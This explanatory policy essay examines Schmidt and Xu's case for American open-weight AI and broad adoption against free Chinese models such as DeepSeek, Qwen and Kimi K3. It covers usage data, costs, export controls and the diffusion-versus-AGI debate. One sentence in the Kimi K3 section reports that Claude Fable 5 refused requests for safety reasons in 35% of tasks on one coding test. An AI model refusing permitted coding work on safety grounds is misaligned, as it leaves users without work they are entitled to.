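# Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu's case for open-weight AI and wide adoption in US competition with China

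## What Schmidt and Xu argued in 2025

In 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu, a researcher in his office who studies China and technology, wrote two opinion articles for the New York Times about US-Chinese competition in artificial intelligence (AI). They argued that Chinese companies were gaining influence by giving capable AI models away, and that Silicon Valley was neglecting the everyday use of AI while it pursued machines with human-level abilities. In his own articles and interviews, Schmidt proposed that the United States respond by publishing more strong models that anyone can download.

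Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Asked at the Hoover Institution why the United States was unprepared for AI, he pointed to China as a newly focused competitor. TIME's *Eric Schmidt* counts him among the most influential voices on AI policy in Washington, where he has worked to bring Silicon Valley closer to the government, above all the Pentagon. He is worth more than $20 billion and invests heavily in technology. He also has his own AI defence startup, as Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful* complained, so he has money at stake when he asks the government to spend more on AI. Xu covered China for Bloomberg News before joining his office, according to Tech Policy Press' *Selina Xu*.

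### Open weights, AGI and diffusion

Much of the dispute is about who holds a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. There are often hundreds of billions of them, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download them, modify the model and run it on their own machines. If the developer keeps the weights, the model is closed, and everyone else uses it through the developer's service or a licensed host, usually for a fee. Schmidt and Xu mostly write "open source", though the Chinese models they have in mind are open-weight, and "open source" strictly requires the code and information about the training data as well. Downloading these models is free, but whoever runs one still pays for chips and electricity, or pays a hosting company.

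Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Goldman (2025) collected several in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. The computer scientists who popularised the term in the early 2000s meant a system that could do any cognitive task a competent human can. Other researchers require it to match human experts on every task. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as a system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People who disagree about whether AGI is near may be using different definitions.

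Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, public services and countries. A model that has the best score on every benchmark has not diffused if no hospital or factory uses it.

### The shock of DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Xu (2025) writes in *From TikTok to DeepSeek* that R1 matched OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at a far lower cost, and that DeepSeek gave the weights away. Investors were alarmed, and shares in Nvidia, the main maker of the chips that train AI models, fell 17% at one point, Benzinga reported.

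Washington had its own reason for alarm, because a Chinese model this close to the American frontier raised doubts about how much the US ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China was achieving. The ban had been in place since 2022, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explained on a podcast by the Center for Humane Technology. Tim Fist, a technology-policy researcher, told Congress that DeepSeek's impact "caught Washington off guard" but should not have been a surprise, since its research was public and people knew that it relied on American chips.

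Part of the shock came from R1's cost, which outsiders could not determine precisely. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Xu called the figures vague and murky, though she still put the cost at least an order of magnitude below some training costs at American frontier labs. The smaller versions of R1, which DeepSeek made by training small models on the large one's outputs (distillation), were harder to dismiss. The smallest could run on a modern iPhone, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, so banning an app would not stop people from using a model already on their phones.

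The argument Schmidt then took up was already in circulation. Before Donald Trump returned to office that month, a contributor to The Hill had warned in *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy* that Chinese open models such as Alibaba's Qwen were among the world's most capable and most preferred, and were quickly setting a global standard.

### The texts, from January to December

In a Washington Post op-ed published on 28 January, Schmidt called DeepSeek's rise "a turning point". China Daily's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek 'turning point' for AI race* (2025), which carries a report by the state news agency Xinhua, and Fortune (2025) both name only Schmidt as the author. According to Xinhua's summary, he argued that China could now compete with fewer resources, so the United States had to intensify its open-source efforts. He asked for more investment in AI infrastructure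 and in projects like Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners had announced a week earlier. He also urged the leading labs to share their training methods, which would help other companies train their own models but would not give them a finished model to adapt, as publishing weights does.

Xu followed with a solo commentary in Fortune on 31 January, arguing against a ban on DeepSeek. Congress had passed a law against TikTok, and she feared DeepSeek would be treated the same way. She granted that some security worries might have merit, since DeepSeek's chatbot censors itself on subjects such as Taiwan and the company stores user data in China. But she thought bans would cut Americans off from foreign breakthroughs and made little sense in an age "when diffusion is inevitable". She expected models to become a commodity, like electricity, with the advantage going to whoever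 had the lowest costs, as it had gone to China in solar panels.

Xu's best evidence of demand was that DeepSeek's app had become the top free app in Apple's store in the United States and 51 other countries. This supports open weights less than it seems to, because people who downloaded the app were using a free chatbot on DeepSeek's own servers and would have had the same experience if the weights had been secret. Xu also didn't call for American open-weight models. She closed by urging America to out-innovate China in order to "reach super-intelligence first", which is odd given what she and Schmidt would write in August.

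In February Schmidt made the case for open models more plainly. Around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris, he told the Financial Times that most of the top American models were closed, with Meta's Llama as the exception. Unless somebody did something about it, he said, "China will ultimately become the open-source leader", as quoted in Slashdot's *Ex-Google Chief Warns West To Focus On Open-Source AI*. He worried that western universities might not be able to afford closed models, and that scientific discovery there would suffer. But a university can download a Chinese model as easily as an American one, so this argument alone doesn't explain why the model should be American. Benzinga reported that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had been on the wrong side of history about open source, Schmidt thought Altman had been "a little too quick" and argued for a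 combination of open and closed models.

The first joint op-ed, "DeepSeek. Temu. TikTok. China Tech Is Starting to Pull Ahead", appeared in the New York Times on 5 May. The Indian newspaper DT Next ran two shortened versions, *DeepSeek, Temu, TikTok, China tech starting to pull ahead* and *Bitter Truth*. Schmidt and Xu wrote that when Schmidt and Henry Kissinger met China's top leaders in July 2023, the leaders did not seem to grasp the power of AI, but when Xu returned to China 19 months later, people were discussing DeepSeek over dinner. They argued that China had developed a real edge in spreading, commercialising and manufacturing technology. They also wrote that American companies charged for access to their models, partly because the models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, while Chinese companies had expanded their influence by letting anyone use, download and modify theirs.

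Schmidt and Xu did not ask American companies to publish weights in either DT Next version. Their nearest thing to a recommendation was that the world "needs to choose America's computing stack", by which they meant algorithms, apps and hardware. A reader could equally take this as a case for exporting closed models and Nvidia chips.

Schmidt and Xu published their second joint op-ed, "Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America", on 19 August. In Goldman's summary, they urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI because the obsession distracts from building useful technology. Goldman also noted that Schmidt had said in April that AGI would arrive "within three to five years", and in March he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about the dangers of an all-or-nothing race for such systems.

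Xu told the Center for Humane Technology that most Chinese companies and officials think about applications, and that the government's AI Plus programme for putting AI to use across the economy does not mention AGI. "They aren't trying to build AGI. They're trying to make a profit," she said. She cautioned that outsiders cannot know exactly what China's top leaders think, and that DeepSeek does believe in AGI. In a spring 2026 interview on Dailymotion, she described the US and China as running towards different finishing lines, and said the most important indicator is which economy first sees real productive impact from AI.

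Schmidt made the argument about poorer countries on a podcast in November. Chang and Hsiao reported in *Eric Schmidt warns global rise of Chinese AI models poses geopolitical risks* that he said many American models are closed and expensive while Chinese ones are often free, which pushes governments on tight budgets towards the Chinese models and could make them the global standard. This is probably the best argument he made all year on the subject, because it holds even if American models stay ahead, since their quality matters little to a government that cannot afford them.

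Schmidt (2025) discussed both adoption and open models in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, his TIME essay of 11 December. He wrote that American labs were pushing towards AGI while China was betting on widespread adoption, and he cited an Edelman poll in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, against 37% of American workers. (Weekly use is weak evidence about which economy gains more, because it counts someone who tidies up an email with a chatbot the same as someone who runs a production line with AI.) He concluded from R1 that "cheap and adaptable models may spread fastest globally".

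By then the complaint about AGI had softened. Schmidt called the stakes of AGI immense and wanted the United States to consolidate its lead at the frontier. But he also warned of "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". He now wanted the country to pursue adoption and open models as well as AGI, because it had to compete "on all fronts".

### The case as a chain of premises

No single text sets out every step of the argument. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

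1. Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. Schmidt and Xu wrote this in May, a little inconsistently: they put China "at parity or pulling ahead" at the AI frontier and then, a few paragraphs later, called its models very close behind. Their example was DeepSeek's March update to its V3 model, by some benchmarks the best non-reasoning model, a category that leaves out o1 and R1. But the argument only needs "close". In 2026 Xu told Dailymotion that the gap was under about six months, if one trusts the benchmarks, and that Chinese models were probably not neck and neck with the American frontier.

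2. The Chinese models are free to download, and the best American ones are not. This is in the May op-ed and in Schmidt's February remarks, and the TIME essay has a milder version. It is the least contested step. By December researchers at Stanford, in Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, called Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in the global competition.

3. Governments and developers with little money will therefore build on the Chinese models. The claim about governments is Schmidt's, from the November podcast. In May he and Xu had written about other users: free distribution makes models more accessible to researchers and developers around the world, and it was "not hard to imagine" businesses whose products and services run on Chinese models. The "therefore" carries a lot of weight here, since a ministry that picks a model also has to find somebody to host it and maintain it, and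 has to trust it.

4. Whoever spreads a technology fastest gains the most from it. The May op-ed presents this as a lesson of history, and its example is the internet, where Western dominance helped America's digital economy to reach $2.6 trillion by 2022.

5. So the United States should publish strong open models of its own, and put the AI it already has to work. The call for open models comes from Schmidt's own pieces, in January, February and December. The call for adoption is in the August op-ed and again in the TIME essay.

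The main weakness in Schmidt and Xu's argument is that they use "spreads" in two senses. Sometimes they mean that a country's own firms and public services use AI, which should raise output at home. At other times they mean that foreigners build on a country's models, which brings influence and perhaps sales. A country could do well at one and badly at the other. Their internet example is about American companies selling to the world, so it isn't evidence of how quickly American factories went online. Hospitals in Ohio can adopt closed models, so the case for adoption at home does not need open weights. The case for open weights rests mainly on what happens abroad.

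Readers of the Slashdot item objected that China can download an American open model too. That is true, but it weakens the conclusion less than they thought, because Schmidt wanted the rest of the world to build on American models, and Chinese access does not prevent that. The objection is stronger against his January request that the labs share their training methods, because sharing them would help Chinese developers improve their own models.

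### What Schmidt asked of the government

Schmidt was much clearer about the goal than about who should pay for it. In January, according to Fortune, he wanted the United States to invest in open-source AI. China Daily's report also lists infrastructure and Stargate, a private venture. Neither report mentions a sum. In the December essay, Schmidt called for deeper collaboration "among government, industry, and research institutions to reclaim open-source leadership". He left adoption to the private sector, which he wanted to retrain workers and make powerful models accessible to small and midsize businesses. He also wanted a solution to the energy bottlenecks that limit computing, but did not say who should provide it. The essay does not include a budget or propose public computing power. Schmidt did not propose that federal agencies buy open models or say what rules, if any, should govern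 their release.

Schmidt and Xu had explained in May why American companies keep their weights private. Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies earn the money back by charging for access. A company that gives its model away needs another way to cover that cost: a grant, free time on government computers, a guaranteed public customer, or another line of business that can carry the loss. These are very different policies with very different costs, and Schmidt did not choose among them, which leaves a real gap in his argument. According to the TIME profile, he has said that America needs an "Apollo program for the age of AI", and taxpayers paid for the original Apollo program.

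## Whether free Chinese models win users and influence abroad

By late 2026 Chinese open-weight models led American ones on almost every public measure of use. Developers downloaded them more often, built more on top of them and sent them more work. There is much less evidence that this lead earns China money or political influence.

### Who uses the models

Most download figures come from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish and download models. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks a selected set of language models, Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads and American models had 723 million. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the previous year at 41%, the largest of any country. That share presumably counts only downloads it can assign to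 a country, because it traced about half of all downloads to individuals and loose groups with no clear base.

Alibaba's Qwen family makes up most of the Chinese total, but reported download counts differ. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, gave 700 million for January 2026. *The ATOM Report* gave almost a billion by March. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, gave over a billion, and in August Fortune (2026) ran a headline figure of 3 billion. Qwen surely grew, but growth alone is unlikely to have tripled the total between March and August, so the counts probably cover different sets of models.

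Download counts also don't measure how much a model is used. A test server that downloads a model every night adds 365 to the count each year, while a company that downloads it once adds only one, even if it serves a million customers with it. Models with under a billion parameters accounted for 83% of all-time downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and no model from 2026 had reached the top 25. The totals therefore provide very little information about the large new models that worry Washington.

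Derivatives are better evidence, because somebody has to adapt a model and publish the result. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, counted over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. Many derivatives may have hardly any users, though.

Research papers show which models people chose for actual work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese families accounted for 60.5% of open-weight use in papers that relied on a single model family. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of papers and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%.

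The most recent figures come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models and counts the tokens, or word fragments, that those models read and write. In the week to 22 November 2026, six Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens, more than half, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). One version of DeepSeek's cheap V4.1 Flash model handled almost a third of the total.

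OpenRouter's data cover only its own customers. They exclude a bank with a direct contract with OpenAI, for example, and anyone who chats with Claude in Anthropic's app. Ramaswamy and Perault overlooked this when they wrote that Chinese open models had reached 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025, a claim based on a study by OpenRouter and their firm, the venture-capital investor Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). They also wrote that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. In an April 2026 Taipei Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, an a16z partner estimated that about 80% of the companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI are using Chinese models. If the figure comes from this estimate, it describes startups looking for American venture capital rather than developers worldwide.

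Free Chinese models have some well-known users abroad. Thorbecke reported that Qwen powers government AI projects in Singapore, and that the American coding startup Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model based on Qwen, according to Lawfare. These are individual cases. In late 2025 Stanford HAI urged policymakers to base their decisions on a "granular understanding of real-world deployment", but nobody seems to have published a systematic count of use by governments, the customers Schmidt worries about most.

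### Kimi K3 and the price of a free model

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model up to then. Within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for coding web interfaces, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But Moonshot conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience".

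These scores come from the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| FrontierSWE (software engineering) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
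| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

K3 is level with the other two where all three score above 85, and falls behind at least one of them on the harder tests. Moonshot ran many of the tests itself, and some comparisons make K3 look stronger than it is. For example, when Fable 5 refused a request for safety reasons, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in 35% of the tasks on one coding test that K3 won. Still, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis largely confirmed Moonshot's results, but found that K3 makes things up more often than its predecessor.

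The premise that Chinese models are close to the American frontier held up well in July. OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot have all released newer models since. However, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models. If much of K3's ability comes from distillation, free Chinese models may stay close behind the frontier, but passing it would be hard.

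Running K3 takes a lot of hardware, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. Its parameters take up 4 bits each, so the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes. A common data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 18 are needed to hold the weights, and the model needs more memory to run. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but this reduces computation, not memory, because the next token may need different ones.

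A ministry that rents 64 chips at an illustrative price of $2 an hour each would pay about $1.1 million a year, not counting the staff to maintain them. If its 2,000 employees each ask ten questions per working day, and each question takes 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including the model's reasoning, the ministry would pay about $165,000 a year to use Moonshot's own paid service instead. That service charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, or 3.3 cents per question. The ministry would need to ask almost seven times as many questions before renting chips became cheaper.

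A small model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. The ministry would pay for little except electricity, but it would get a much weaker model.

A government on a tight budget that wants a top model is therefore choosing between a paid Chinese service and a paid American one, and the Chinese price advantage is shrinking. K3 costs much more than its predecessor, and The Decoder took the increase as a sign that very cheap Chinese AI was ending. Open weights can still help a ministry that never downloads them, because other companies can host the model within the terms of Moonshot's licence. Competition between hosts puts downward pressure on the price, and the ministry can pick a host in its own country and keep its data there.

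### From users to influence

The OpenRouter data show that high use does not always bring high revenue. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news portal, cites the service's ranking of models by customer spending. In software implementation, the task with the largest share of spending, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% and the highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1%. Developers apparently send bulk work to cheap Chinese models and pay for American ones when the job matters more.

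Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that free models create demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. Kotasthane and colleagues point out that Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34% in the quarter to September 2025, partly because developers were running free Qwen models on its paid cloud service. But that figure doesn't separate foreign customers from Chinese ones, and Moonshot and DeepSeek don't have a comparable cloud business.

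USCC described a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps improve the models, which leads to more adoption. Part of this is plausible, since Chinese labs learn from each other's published models. But someone who runs a model on their own machines sends nothing back to its developer. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in 2025 that publishing weights does not help improve the base model, though it can bring in customers who build products on it.

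Political leverage is even harder to find. An article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to build telephone networks in Africa. Ethiopia could not do without its network, and it needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. On this view, the free model helps Chinese companies enter a market, and the dependence comes from the chips, cloud contracts and support around it.

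The analogy is weak for the model itself. Replacing a national phone network takes years, but a developer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing a line of code, and many do. In that same November week, the leading American models' volume rose by almost 30%, and a new Tencent model debuted in fourth place. Meta's Llama was the default open model until Qwen replaced it in 2025, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. Llama's popularity did not tie developers to American models for long. A ministry that has adapted a model to its own documents and trained its staff on it would find switching harder, though probably still much easier than replacing a phone network.

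Beijing also cannot withdraw a model that a foreign government has already downloaded. The US government can cut off foreign access to a closed model, as it did in June 2026 when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. The department later lifted the controls. The day after they began, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and promised access without borders, and Rio published its Qwen-based model a day after that. Lawfare treats both releases as responses to the controls. Rio must have chosen Qwen well before then, since building a model takes a city more than two days, but the episode gave other governments a good reason to want weights of their own.

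China's government is trying to use the models for diplomacy. In June, while the G7 countries discussed which "trusted partners" should have access to American models, China's top diplomat called for a global AI cooperation organisation (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). In July President Xi Jinping announced a 29-country body and 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. This may bring goodwill, but the download figures cannot show whether any government has changed a vote or a contract because it runs Qwen.

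### If China stops giving models away

In March 2024, before Moonshot published any weights, Yang said that it would very likely be irrational for a company with a leading model to give it away, but that companies that were behind might do so. If he was right, Chinese labs should become less open as they catch up. One sign of this is that Alibaba released its third proprietary model in April 2026. Thorbecke considered this a partial retreat. She thought Chinese labs gain too much from openness to abandon it, and expected a mix of open and closed releases. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has always kept its models closed.

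On 7 July Reuters reported that the Chinese government was considering export controls on the country's AI models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbs on overseas access to their most advanced models, and one option was to bar public release. Ten days later, in a speech in Shanghai, Xi urged his audience to encourage open source but also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected a compromise in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

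On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. Access through apps and paid online services would also be exempt. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) adds that models with 2 trillion or more parameters could face restrictions. If this is right, K3 would be exempt because its weights are already public, but a successor of the same size might not be. Chinese companies could then keep selling access to their best models abroad while publishing only smaller ones, much as Google does now.

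Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. Z.ai was still publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in October, so companies hadn't stopped. But Kotasthane and colleagues predicted in August that restrictions would begin around late 2028, and that date now looks too late.

Schmidt warned that free Chinese models would become the world's default. If China closed its best models, that danger would shrink and this part of his case would weaken. But in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic*, Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls China's move an opportunity. He wants America and its allies to publish open-weight models at scale and on a dependable schedule, so that anyone who builds on one can count on the next. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) makes much the same argument.

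Hsu is probably right that American companies would have an opening if Chinese companies closed their models, since foreign developers would still want free models and the Chinese ones they had already downloaded would slowly go out of date. But American companies might not take it. Competition from free Chinese models is one reason they publish weights, and if it eases, keeping their models closed becomes more attractive. The Chinese closure would make Schmidt's proposal less urgent but more likely to succeed, provided someone pays for it.

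### What the United States has done

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. It left developers to decide whether to publish weights, and recommended support such as easier access to computing power for startups and academics. The plan came out between Schmidt and Xu's two joint op-eds, but that isn't evidence that they influenced it, since others were making the argument before them.

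American companies have published more open-weight models since. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was among OpenRouter's nine most-used models in November 2026. Nvidia can pay for its open models by selling chips to the people who run them.

The largest public push came on 24 July 2026, a week after K3's release, in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter hosted by Microsoft. The signatories asked policymakers to expand access to computing, invest in shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a legitimate technique. Like Schmidt, they argued that America would win by spreading AI through factories, hospitals and farms.

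Nearly all the signatories stand to gain. Nvidia, AMD and Dell sell hardware to whoever runs the models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out machines, and a16z invests in startups that want to avoid paying frontier prices. Meta and Mistral publish their own models. OpenAI signed a few days late, according to CEPA, and Anthropic is not on the list. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but the signatories did not promise to publish anything themselves, and OpenAI and Google still keep their best models closed. A separate group of nearly 200 startups wrote to the government to oppose limits on their use of Chinese models. People's Daily's *Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026) called this a vote of confidence in China's open-source AI.

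Think tanks have mostly argued along the same lines. Williams (2026), in CSIS's *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) opposes a ban on Chinese models and predicts that American open models would spread widely if they were as good as the best Chinese ones. The record of gpt-oss casts doubt on that prediction. Interconnects rated it highly enough to think that America could have the smartest open models again in 2026, yet researchers hardly use it. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, so a developer can nearly always find one of the right size and expect another soon. That makes Hsu's dependable schedule look more useful than a single excellent release.

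It would also cost a lot. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million to train one frontier open-weight model in 2026. Ramaswamy and Perault want federal agencies to consider open models when they buy AI, and want Washington to fund development and shared computing. They cite a German fund as a precedent, but it has spread about €24.6 million over more than 60 software projects, far less than the estimated cost of one such model. Brookings notes that investors have put far less into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

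Schmidt has become more confident that Chinese models will spread abroad. At a conference in San Francisco on 22 October 2026, he put the gap between American and Chinese AI at about six months, down from one or two years, and predicted that most countries would use Chinese models. He also said that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), which paraphrased his remarks. If one developer with a copy of Qwen is enough for a country to count, the forecast has probably come true already. If he meant that most governments and large companies will rely mainly on Chinese models, only a handful of cases support it so far, and by the time that happens Beijing may no longer allow the best of those models to be free.

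## Whether to put adoption ahead of the race to AGI

In August 2025, Schmidt and Xu told Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Since then, AI has improved much faster than their op-ed led readers to expect, which makes frontier development harder to neglect. But better AI has raised output by much less than one would expect from its test scores, as advocates of adoption would predict.

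### Ding's diffusion marathon

The best historical argument for adoption comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries came out ahead in past industrial revolutions more by spreading new technologies throughout their economies than by inventing them first. His theory covers general-purpose technologies, which have uses in almost every industry and keep improving.

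He gives electricity as one example in an interview that Climateer Investing's *China vs. USA* (2026) reposted from the South China Morning Post. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but by 1970 the United States had spread it most widely. Even there, productivity rose only four decades after the first dynamo, because engineers had to develop complementary inventions such as steam turbines and factories had to change. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor kept the old shafts and belts and gained little. The larger gains came once each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the floor to suit the work.

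The Soviet comparison doesn't prove Ding's point, because the two countries differed in almost everything else that affects growth, and a rich country can also afford to electrify sooner. The delay is the more useful part of the example, because if AI follows the same pattern, whoever has the best model in 2026 may have gained little from it by 2036.

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) includes Ding's advice that Washington prepare for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. But when Ding (2023) testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he said that his argument was mainly about economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. Much of the case for reaching AGI first is military, so his argument leaves out a lot.

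Ding also disagrees with Schmidt and Xu about which country is ahead in adoption. He told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), however, claims that China may be years ahead in deployment.

Surveys and estimates disagree about whether the US or China uses AI more. The Edelman poll that Schmidt cited in December put Chinese employees far ahead in weekly use. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites Microsoft's estimate from November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% in China, though Microsoft probably measures Chinese use less accurately. In a McKinsey survey from March 2025, the two were nearly level, at 57% in North America and 56% in Greater China. China clearly leads in factory robots, with 54% of the world's new installations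 in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. But many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI.

### China's focus on applications

China's AI Plus plan reads like a strategy for Ding's marathon. The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released it on 26 August, a week after Schmidt and Xu's op-ed. It calls for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to fully enter a "smart society" stage by 2035. A separate manufacturing plan, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

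The percentages are less impressive than they look, because the plan does not define what they are percentages of and counts phones, computers, cars and wearables with AI features as smart devices. China could get most of the way to 70% as people replace their old phones, even if no factory produces more.

Xu's account of China as absorbed in applications rests partly on her visit to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. She told the Center for Humane Technology podcast that robots were everywhere and families came for a weekend outing, though she admitted some of it was hype and some robots fell over. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher who appeared with her, offered better evidence by describing what the government rewards. It tells local officials that if they subsidise an AI company, they should subsidise an application that makes sense in their area, rather than telling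 them to pool their computing power for DeepSeek.

Sheehan qualified this by saying that DeepSeek's founder believes in AGI and seems to think, much as Sam Altman does, that reaching it depends largely on computing power. Sheehan also could not rule out that China was slowly collecting chips in a bunker for a giant data centre. AI Plus supports basic research on models and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which the government could build on if it later decided to pursue AGI. China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes exploring paths to general AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

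If China emphasises applications because it lacks chips rather than by choice, it could join the race to AGI as soon as its own chips improve, and an American policy that assumed otherwise would be out of date. There is good evidence for a shortage. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale wouldn't make sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to CIW's account of Stanford's AI Index, although Chinese state funds complicate the comparison.

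But China's preference for applications is older than its chip shortage. Sheehan told Transformer that AI Plus fits how the Communist Party imagined AI six years ago, as a tool for economic, political and social goals. That was before the American chip controls of 2022. Beijing has also turned down some computing power it could have had. Graylin reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government required companies to get approval before buying it, and that apparently none had been sold by spring 2026. A government that expected AGI to decide the competition within a few years would hardly have restricted those purchases. So China's focus on applications looks like a real choice, which the shortage has made easier to keep to.

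### How a lead could compound

The case for putting the race to AGI first depends on AI speeding up AI research. A lab with the best model uses it to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, so it builds the next model sooner. That model then speeds up the work again.

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, and the leader's AI doubles the speed of the leader's research every six months. The follower gets the same boost when its models reach the same level. The table measures progress in months of work at the original speed.

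| Time | Leader | Follower | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After 6 months | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| After 12 months | 42 | 18 | 24 |

The follower still reaches each level of progress six months after the leader, but those six months now contain four times as much progress. If the follower also has too few chips to get the full boost, the delay grows beyond six months. A country that had spent those years putting older models into hospitals and factories might then face a rival with far better weapons, science and software.

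This is also a reply to Ding. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of installing AI, whereas people had to redesign factories around the electric motor. The four-decade wait might therefore be much shorter for AI, and the country leading at the frontier could then catch up in adoption faster than the country leading in adoption could catch up at the frontier.

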